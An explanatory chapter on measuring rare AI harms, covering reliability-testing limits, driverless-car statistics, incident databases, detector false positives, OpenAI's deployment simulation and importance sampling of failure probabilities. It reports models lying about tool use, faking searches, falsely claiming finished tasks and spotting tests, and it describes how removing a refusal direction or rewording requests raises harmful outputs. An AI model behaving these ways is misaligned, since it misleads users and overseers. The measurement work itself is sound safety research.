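Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made this argument about safety-critical software. The best-known requirement at the time was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical systems in civil aircraft. A fleet of a thousand aircraft flies so many hours over 30 years that this rate still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

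They considered an observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a system run for t₀ hours without failure. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

which is one half when t equals t₀. (The Gamma calculation with α = 1 and β = 0 gives the same formula.) To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion, or about 114,000 years. For the chat service, a million clean test messages would give such an observer even odds on the next million, which the service handles in 86 seconds.

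Removing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault after it caused a failure. The total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and each contributes less to the failure rate. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure can show that it hasn't. Developers of AI models face the same difficulty after retraining, because the failure-free record was collected on the old version.

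Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the argument to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need

ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. The required confidence matters too. At the 50% level that carmakers sometimes use for components, 64 million miles would be enough, while 99% would take 422 million.

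The figure of 275 million miles is optimistic because it assumes the cars have no fatal crashes along the way. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of having none. A fleet ten times safer would still have at least one death about a quarter of the time. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. This requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, deaths, where 1.96 is the number of standard deviations that covers 95% of a normal distribution. At the human rate, that means driving 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

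Companies have since driven much further than test fleets could. Waymo, the largest American operator, announced its 100 millionth autonomous mile in July 2025 and its 200 millionth in February 2026. But mileage on this scale comes from putting the cars into service, so it comes too late to help a regulator decide whether to allow them on the road at all.

Software can run much faster in simulation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisit their earlier argument and accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They also reject the common reading that they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. But as tests grow longer, the main source of doubt shifts from sample size to whether the test itself is right. If the program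 that grades the outputs misses half of all failures at random, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it misses an entire type of failure, even a billion clean trials provide no evidence about that type.

### How far prior evidence helps

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, object that earlier calculations of the required mileage ignored everything companies already know about a car before road testing, such as evidence from its design. They propose a form of *conservative Bayesian inference*. In general, the assessor using such a method states only a few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation assumes the least favourable prior distribution that fits those beliefs.

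A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, from design evidence, that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and has no view on the remaining 10%. The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at a tenth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate, where a dangerous car is most likely to survive the test. If r is the human rate, then after n miles without a death the probability that the car is no worse than a human driver is

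0.9 × exp(−0.1rn) / (0.9 × exp(−0.1rn) + 0.1 × exp(−rn))

With the prior belief, confidence reaches 95% after 76 million miles, compared with 275 million without it. An assessor who was only 50% sure at the start would need 300 million miles, slightly more than the 275 million needed without a prior belief, and one who was already 95% sure would need no road test. The comparison is only approximate because the two calculations use different notions of confidence.

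The method therefore reduces the miles needed only if there are good grounds for the initial belief. The calculation uses that belief conservatively, but this does not make the belief more credible. Littlewood and Strigini had already found that an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially hold the million-hour belief before testing begins.

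They also doubted that a good development process could justify such a belief. If a developer's last n systems all met their target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next system will miss its target. The formula also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar software systems are. This seems an even greater problem for AI models whose abilities change a lot between versions.

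*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a follow-up to the work by Zhao and colleagues, claims only that the method supports feasible arguments for certain ranges of required reliability and prior belief. One of the researchers involved conceded in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a system safety mailing list, that strong claims "remain hard to prove." For AI harms, prior evidence probably helps most where a developer has long records from a similar earlier model, and least for an ability that no earlier model had.

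### Incident databases and the missing denominator

Anthropic could count its incidents because it had the transcripts. The affected companies could not have supplied the count, since neither of the two that Anthropic had managed to reach by July had noticed the intrusion. For harms outside a company's own logs, researchers often turn to public databases built mainly from news reports. The number of incidents in such a database depends on three things:

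recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

Even if every incident were recorded, a count would give only the product of usage and the rate of harm per use. Recorded incidents may double because people use AI twice as much, because each use is twice as likely to cause harm, or because journalists are twice as likely to report a case, and each explanation calls for a different response.

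Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Even choosing a denominator is difficult. For AI in hospitals, he describes three candidates: every output of a model, every clinical decision that a model informs, and every patient encounter in which a model is active. If a hospital had ten harmful outcomes, 10,000 such encounters, 40,000 decisions and two million outputs, its rate would be 1 in 1,000 encounters, 1 in 4,000 decisions or 1 in 200,000 outputs. Counting outputs gives the most detail, but most outputs run in the background and no clinician sees them. Encounters are the easiest to count, but counting them treats a trivial use of AI the same as one that decided the treatment.

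The share of harms recorded is no easier to determine. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, make a record and pass it to someone who reports it. Whoever runs the database must then find the report and judge it relevant. If each filter let through half the cases that reached it, one in 64 would enter the database. Sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers pass more easily than slow or diffuse ones.

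Databases also differ in how they count. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database (AIID), which relies on submissions from contributors, held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218. The OECD monitor automatically groups news articles within a four-day window, so coverage of one event over several weeks can appear as several incidents.

### Separating exposure from harm

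In the framework of Mengesha and colleagues, the analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods and compares their growth. The trend is *escalating* if exposure and harm per unit of exposure both rise, *mitigating* if exposure rises but harm per unit falls, *concentrating* if exposure falls but harm per unit rises, and *receding* if both fall. A trend can also be *unclassifiable*.

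The analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor, and a Monte Carlo simulation calculates the probability of each class. These factors describe 95% ranges, so they aren't directly comparable with the 90% factors used for the chat service.

| | Harm, 2024 to 2025 | Exposure, 2024 to 2025 | Harm per unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars in the US | 537 to 1,021 reported crashes | 57 to 187 million miles | 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles |
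| Chatbots and self-harm in the US | 2.4 to 4 million harmful conversations | 4 to 12 million relevant conversations | 60% to 33% |

Total harm rose in both cases, but harm per unit fell, so both trends count as mitigating. A reader who saw only the first column might conclude that the systems had become more dangerous.

The conclusion about cars is fairly strong. Manufacturers and operators must report these crashes to a federal agency, so the share recorded should be high and stable. The 2025 mileage estimate is weaker, because Mengesha and colleagues scaled up Waymo's own mileage using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles. Both are below the 2024 rate, which fits the simulation's 91% probability for mitigating.

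The self-harm result is based on much less evidence. No public source counts harmful conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of relevant conversations and multiplied it by the share of poor responses that OpenAI's published figures implied for ChatGPT. Dividing the result by the number of conversations gives back that share, so the apparent improvement is OpenAI's own measurement of its failure probability, f, applied to every other chatbot. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although both include the same estimate of user numbers and an error in that estimate would cancel out of the ratio. The 59% probability of mitigating may therefore be too high or too low, depending on how well OpenAI's figures describe its competitors.

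The incident databases could not have shown whether the rate changed. Searches of AIID found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but some of the 2025 entries summarised a pattern of harm rather than a single case. Counting the people or conversations behind each entry raised the 2025 total from 12 to between 10,014 and 110,025. After summaries and duplicates were removed, the OECD data contained one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. If the expected number had been the same in both years, there would be a 31% chance (5 in 16) that at least three of the four cases fell in 2025. A rise from one to three is therefore weak evidence of any change, even before considering exposure or reporting.

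The rate of deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks usually go unreported. In their study of AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, Mengesha and colleagues found that one annual industry report listed 117 data breaches at large firms in one year and 50 the next, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attribute the apparent fall at large firms mostly to noise and changes in who contributed data, and leave the trend unclassified.

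### Checking a database against mandatory reports

California's records on driverless cars allow a rare test of AIID, a news-based database. Companies testing the cars must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and file their mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these records with AIID over 85 months and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the monthly counts. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

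They also used a set of rules to assign each month to one of six phases, from no known incidents through rapid expansion to rare and controlled harm. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The low kappa is partly due to how sparse the database is. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while the DMV data was never in the "no incidents" phase, so the phase labels could have matched in at most 39 months (46%). Kappa also depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between phases. The correlation between the counts doesn't depend on those boundaries, and its weakness also supports the conclusion that the database was a poor guide to how collisions rose and fell.

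Abraham and colleagues then divided the AIID incidents by the miles driven. The count was almost flat and the rate per mile appeared to fall, which they take as a sign that the incidents were due to growth in driving rather than growing danger. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with an unchanged rate. For deepfakes, no agency records exposure, so they substituted the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. That measures interest in the tools but gives little information about how many fake videos people make or how many victims see them.

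New reporting laws will produce more incident reports, but these won't necessarily improve estimates of the rate. Under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and Mengesha and colleagues note that neither is required to combine or publish them. California's rules for driverless cars are more useful for estimating a rate because they require companies to report both the collisions and the miles driven.

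## Measuring risky requests and failures in real traffic

A company that runs a chatbot can search its own logs, which contain both the events and the exposure, to measure either the base rate, b, or the product b × f, the share of interactions that contain a risky request and get a harmful response. The product is enough for a recurrence estimate, and studies of real traffic often report only that.

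Knowing b on its own matters when the failure probability f changes. In the chat service, b × f is 1 in 100 million, or 10 harmful responses a day. That could mean 10,000 risky requests a day with a failure probability of 0.1%, or 100 with a failure probability of 10%. If someone publishes a trick that defeats the model's refusals every time, the service will give 10,000 harmful responses a day in the first case and 100 in the second.

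Dividing a published b × f by a published b rarely gives a usable f. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that a later model, GPT-5.4, reinforced or escalated delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 responses. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a failure probability of 52%. That is hard to believe, since an earlier GPT-5 model responded acceptably in 92% of OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations on mental health. The October estimate and the 2026 paper used different definitions and covered different users. To measure f, an analyst should find a set of risky interactions and grade the responses in that same set.

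### When most flags are false

Nobody can read a billion messages a day, so companies use automated detectors. A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of risky messages it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless messages it flags. Suppose the chat service has a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Risky messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
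| Sent per day | 10,000 | 999,990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,000 | 999,990 |
| Missed or correctly passed | 1,000 | 998,990,010 |

About 99% of the flags are false. An analyst who took the share of flagged messages as the base rate b would overestimate it by a factor of 101.

The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), a study of machine-written research papers, traces to 1978. Let q be the share of messages flagged, s the sensitivity and a the false-positive rate. Flags come from both groups, so

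q = s × b + a × (1 − b)

and solving for b gives

b = (q − a) / (s − a)

For the chat service this is (0.00100899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), which returns the true value of 1 in 100,000. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a relative error of 1% in the false-positive rate shifts the corrected b by slightly more than its true value. If the analyst believes the false-positive rate is 0.099% instead of 0.1%, the corrected b is 2.1 in 100,000, and if the analyst believes it is 0.101%, the corrected b is negative.

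Measuring the false-positive rate to within 1% of its true value takes about 38,000 false positives, by the same calculation that gave 96 deaths for driverless cars. If the rate is 0.1%, that means testing the detector on 38 million harmless messages. The study of research papers could run its detectors on papers from 2020 to 2022 and count every flag as false, but chatbot companies have no comparable archive of messages known to be harmless.

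People can instead read a random sample of the flags. Out of 10,000 flags, about 89 would be genuine, enough to estimate the number of genuine flags to within about 21%. But if reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of the false flags, they would add another 99 and double the estimate. Reading flags also doesn't measure how many risky messages the detector missed. If reviewers read 50,000 unflagged messages and found nothing, there could still be up to 60,000 missed requests a day by the rule of three, far more than the 9,000 the detector caught.

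The image-sharing company Pinterest uses a more general version of this approach to estimate the share of views that go to forbidden content each day, as described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). The system samples items more often if they have many views or a high risk score, then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection. Even items with the lowest scores have some chance of selection, so poor risk scores make the estimate less precise but don't introduce sampling bias.

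A language model labels the sampled items, so false positives still affect the estimate. When violations are rare, false positives distort it much more than missed cases do. If the true share is 0.1% and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the apparent violations are false, whereas a sensitivity of 90% lowers the count by only a tenth. Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured share. For the chat service, the false-positive rate is 99% of the measured share.

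They also estimate the detector's error rates on a random sample of the same traffic, because a detector may make most of its mistakes on one kind of content. In its GPT-5.5 safety report, OpenAI traced a low score on hateful content to requests for translations of hateful text, which its rules allow. A false-positive rate measured on traffic with few translation requests would be too low for a service with many.

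OpenAI warns in its October 2025 post that catching a useful share of unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives, but it gives no error rates for the detectors behind its estimates. If the 0.01% for psychosis and mania is the share of messages flagged, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.01%, or false flags alone would exceed the total. The true share could still be far lower than 0.01%.

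### Converting between users and messages

OpenAI reported that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million weekly users, that is more than a million people. The figure is easy to misuse because it counts users, and the percentage of messages with such signs could be different.

To convert a share of users into a share of messages, an analyst needs two more numbers:

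share of messages = share of users × (risky messages per affected user / messages per average user)

Converting a share of users into a share of messages requires message counts for both affected users and all users over the same period as the share of users. ChatGPT users send an average of about 25 messages a week, so if 0.15% of them each sent one explicit message in a week, about 0.006% of messages (0.15% / 25) would be explicit.

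OpenAI's figure of 0.05% of messages is an upper limit, because it also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. So the share of messages with explicit signs should be between 0.006% and 0.05%. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is 150,000 to 1.25 million messages. Reading the 0.15% as a share of messages would give 3.75 million, which is 3 to 25 times too many.

Where OpenAI used the same definition for users and messages, the formula can be used to estimate how many such messages each affected user sends on average. For emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the shares are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages, which implies about five messages per affected user a week. For psychosis and mania, the shares are 0.07% and 0.01%, which implies between three and four. The second estimate is rough because 0.01% could be rounded from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the true average could be as low as two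 or as high as five.

A share of users also depends on the period it covers. If about 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the share over a year is about 0.15% when they are the same people every week and close to 8% when they are different people each week. We can't tell from the weekly figure alone which is true, and the two cases would require quite different responses from a health service.

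For some risks, a single message is too small a unit to measure. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a request that looks ordinary by itself can have a different meaning when the user has shown signs of distress or harmful intent earlier, sometimes in a separate conversation. A detector that reads one message at a time would miss such cases and underestimate b. Counting conversations or users would help, as long as the analyst measures V in the same unit.

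### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Before releasing a model, a developer has no traffic from it in which to measure b × f. The developer can instead use *deployment simulation*, which replays conversations from an earlier model. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took a random sample of user messages from ChatGPT, kept the conversation up to each message and had the new model write the next response. Another model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad responses is the forecast of b × f, which in effect combines the old model's base rate with the new model's failure probability.

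The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before answering. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People planning serious misuse might well choose settings that keep their conversations out of the sample, so the results probably represent them less well than ordinary users.

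The team made its forecasts for the three earlier models in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, it registered one set on 6 March 2026, before the release, and a second on 20 April, after improving the simulation. The main results use the second set, which the team registered after the model was in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The table compares some of the forecasts with what the graders found in real traffic, in cases per 100,000 responses. The last two columns show simpler forecasts. One uses GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast for GPT-5.4. The other is based on *challenging prompts*, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

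| Misbehaviour | Actual rate | Simulation | Previous model's rate | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | none |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | none |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

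OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the post that accompanied the paper, reports a median error of 1.5 times and notes that errors in the tail can be "roughly 10x larger." The paper's full results for GPT-5.4 have the same median, and the largest error is 21 times, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was within a factor of about three in 18 of the 20 categories, so an uncertainty factor of 3 for b × f would be a reasonable first guess for similar behaviours. The made-up factors for b and f in the chat service combine to about 17.

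These errors measure how far the forecast was from the later measurement, and the same graders produced both. If a grader wrongly flags 10 in 100,000 harmless responses, it does so before and after release, and the forecast may look accurate even though both rates are far too high. The median of 1.5 therefore doesn't include the detector errors described above.

### Comparison with simpler forecasts

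Challenging prompts are a poor guide to failure rates in real traffic because people chose them for their difficulty. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in 6.7% of its responses to such prompts but in only 0.11% of its responses in real traffic. To estimate the rate in real traffic from the rate on challenging prompts, Williams and colleagues fitted a curve for each category to the results of three earlier models. These estimates can be badly wrong. On challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, the failure rate fell from 7.7% to zero between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the rate in real traffic fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

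Simulation came closer to the actual rate than challenging prompts did in six of the nine categories the team could compare. Across all three model changes, 13 comparable rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12, and challenging prompts 7. The statistical test on the size of the rates gave p = 0.047, but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

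The previous model's rate was a much stronger baseline. Simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). The previous rate's median error was also a factor of 1.5, and its largest error was only a factor of 5.

OpenAI emphasises the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, arguing that they are the most important to get right. Simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in eight of them. But choosing these categories favours simulation, because a forecast of no change is off by at least that factor in all of them. In the other nine categories, simulation was more accurate in only three. A developer can't know before release which categories will change this much, so it should probably start from the previous rate and use simulation to look for large changes. For example, simulation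 almost exactly predicted a tripling in the rate of lying about tools.

### Where the errors come from

A replay can go wrong because users send different messages to the new model or because the simulated system behaves differently from the real one. The team separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from real traffic had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, including calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the change in users' messages would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5.

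This is encouraging evidence that b changes slowly from one model to the next, but only for similar chatbots a few months apart. Rates of misbehaviour varied within a single model's lifetime, often by more than between models. Changes to the system's instructions may explain some of that variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, to match the traffic the new model will receive.

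Agents are harder to simulate because they edit files, run programs and send requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. For 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, the team used another model to simulate the results of the agent's actions. At first, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original run, the code as it was at the time, records of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

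Replays also reduce the risk that a model behaves better because it recognises a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. OpenAI has since begun using the method routinely, and its safety report on GPT-5.6 includes a section of forecasts made this way.

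### Replays with public data

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's logs, so the team tested whether WildChat could be used instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to publication. Estimates from replaying 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would misbehave more in a category were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

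*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories, and 95% of its forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. The actual rates span a factor of about 10,000, so an outsider could still use forecasts this imprecise to learn which failures are common and which are rare.

In six categories connected with agents and tools, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all the misalignment categories, most of which are in this group, so the two figures are probably based on different measures. The estimates were weaker for these six categories because two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted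 of only a greeting.

Outsiders also can't see a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. Without it, the average error rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most, roughly tripling, for cases in which the model hides its uncertainty.

### The floor

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. This fits the size of the three smaller samples, in which a behaviour at that rate would appear once on average. The paper sets a stricter standard for discovering a new kind of misbehaviour, because the reviewers might overlook a single case. It assumes they will notice any kind that appears at least ten times. With 700,000 conversations, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they can be 95% sure of finding any kind that occurs in at least 1 in 35,000 responses.

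At a billion messages a day, a failure rate at the floor of 1 in 200,000 would produce 5,000 harmful responses a day. At the chat service's harm probability, those responses would cause one harmful event every two days instead of one every 1,000 days. The service's actual failure rate is 500 times below the floor, so a simulation of 200,000 conversations would almost certainly contain no such failures.

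The developer would have to replay a billion messages, a full day of traffic, to see ten failures at that rate. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, much as Pinterest does. Other methods estimate very small failure probabilities for a given request. None of these methods helps if a new model has an ability that no earlier model had, because the old conversations may contain no requests that would use it.

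## The probability that a model fails on a given request

Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Each risky request therefore has its own failure probability, and the f in a recurrence estimate is an average over all of them:

f = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here pᵢ is the probability that request i gets a harmful response, and wᵢ is that request's share of all the risky requests people send.

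Suppose the model fails 90% of the time on ten of the chat service's 10,000 daily risky requests, and once in 10,000 on the other 9,990. The ten produce nine harmful responses a day and the rest produce one, so f is 1 in 1,000, as before, although no request fails at that rate. If people sent 20 of the high-failure requests instead of ten, f would nearly double without any change in the model or the base rate. A random test sample of 100 risky requests has a 90% chance of containing no high-failure requests. The tester would then estimate f at 1 in 10,000, ten times too low, however often they repeated each request.

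### Asking the same question 10,000 times

To see how often models fail on a fixed request, Angell and colleagues gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. They used no jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals). They first took each model's *greedy* answer, produced by always picking the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Then they drew 10,000 random answers to each request. Another language model, trained to grade harmfulness, scored them.

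| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An evaluator who read one greedy answer per request would have missed almost all the requests on which Llama-3.1-8B can fail. But the last column counts a request that fails once in 10,000 answers the same as one that fails every time, so it is not an estimate of f.

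Some of the increase may also come from the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests would get at least one false flag even if the model never failed. The judge seems to do better than this on Olmo's answers, since only 17.9% of requests got any flag. If its false-positive rate there is the same for every request, that rate can't be much above 1 in 50,000. At that rate, false flags would explain only a small part of Llama's 74%, though the judge may make more mistakes on Llama's style of answer.

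### Importance sampling

Sampling this way took over three million answers per model. *Importance sampling*, a standard method for rare events, needs far fewer because it draws the answers from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. It has five steps:

1. Make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often.
2. Draw k answers, x₁ to xₖ, from the altered copy.
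3. Judge each answer, with J(x) = 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't.
4. Calculate the probability P(x) that the original model would write exactly that answer, and the probability Q(x) that the altered copy would. Each is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens.
5. Give each harmful answer the weight P(x)/Q(x), add up the weights and divide by k.

As a formula,

estimate of pᵢ = (1/k) × Σ J(xⱼ) × P(xⱼ)/Q(xⱼ)

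The altered copy produces answer x with probability Q(x), which cancels the Q(x) in the weight. The estimate therefore equals, on average, the sum of P(x) over all harmful answers, which is the original model's failure probability.

Suppose only one harmful answer is possible. The original model writes it once in 10,000 times, and the altered copy writes it 20% of the time. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 100 are harmful. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 1/2,000, so the weights add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000, which is typically off by about 9%. If the 500 answers came from the original model instead, they would have a 95% chance of including no failures, and matching the 9% error would take about 1.25 million answers.

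Angell and colleagues saved a factor of 10 to 20, much less than in this ideal case, because real harmful answers take many forms and the weights vary. They made their altered copies by *activation steering*. They averaged the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while reading text) over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and used the difference as a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of this direction while the model runs makes it less likely to refuse. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they could blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They chose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

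With this method, 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The evidence is weaker for lower probabilities. The reference values came from 10,000 direct samples, and when only one of those is harmful, the upper end of the 95% interval for the true rate is 220 times the lower end. The comparison also left out requests with no harmful answer in the direct sample. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the lowest non-zero reference value was 1 in 10,000.

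### Rewording a request

With a cheaper estimator, Angell and colleagues could test how much the wording matters. They had xAI's Grok-3 model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to trick the target models. These are the results for one randomly chosen request:

| Model | Failure probability, original wording | Failure probability, worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
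| Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The figures for Phi-4 and Llama on the original wording are too low to confirm by direct sampling, but a simpler test supports the general result. For 100 of the requests, the team sampled 100 answers to the original and 100 to its most harmful rewording. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings.

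The worst of 25 rewordings overstates the effect of a typical one, but the worst wordings contribute most to the average failure probability. If people used all 26 versions of the request equally often, and the other 24 rewordings were as safe as the original, Llama's average failure probability would be 1.1%, about 80,000 times the figure for the original wording. An analyst who tests only one wording of each request may therefore estimate f very poorly.

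Some paraphrases may have changed more than the style. In one published pair, the paraphrase leaves out the user's stated intention to deceive, which makes the request look more innocent. Variation between wordings also helps someone who keeps rephrasing a request until one version works. Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to predict the highest failure probability in a larger set of requests.

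### More requests or more answers to each

If an evaluator can collect only a fixed number of answers, the best way to allocate them depends on the purpose. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared five answers per prompt with 150, using 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies.

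| | 5 answers per prompt | 150 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, unsafe responses | 7.50% | 7.54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompts seen to fail | 771 | 1,554 |
| Gemma 3n E4B, unsafe responses | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Gemma 3n E4B, prompts seen to fail | 84 | 290 |

For Qwen, the number of prompts with an observed failure doubled, while the average failure rate hardly changed. A prompt that fails 1% of the time usually produces no failures in five answers. About one time in 20 it produces one, giving a measured failure rate of 20%, so the average over thousands of prompts is about right.

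The general rule follows from the variance of the estimate of f. With M requests drawn at random from the traffic and N answers to each, it is

B/M + W/(M × N)

where B is the variance of the failure probabilities between requests and W is the average variance among answers to the same request. If the total number of answers, M × N, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, and only more requests can reduce the first. For f, it is therefore best to take one answer to each of as many requests as possible.

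When a few requests cause most failures, the estimate of f is much more accurate if the sampled answers are spread over many requests. For the chat service, with its ten badly handled requests a day, sampling one answer to each of 100,000 requests gives a typical error of 10% in f, while sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 requests gives a typical error of 90%.

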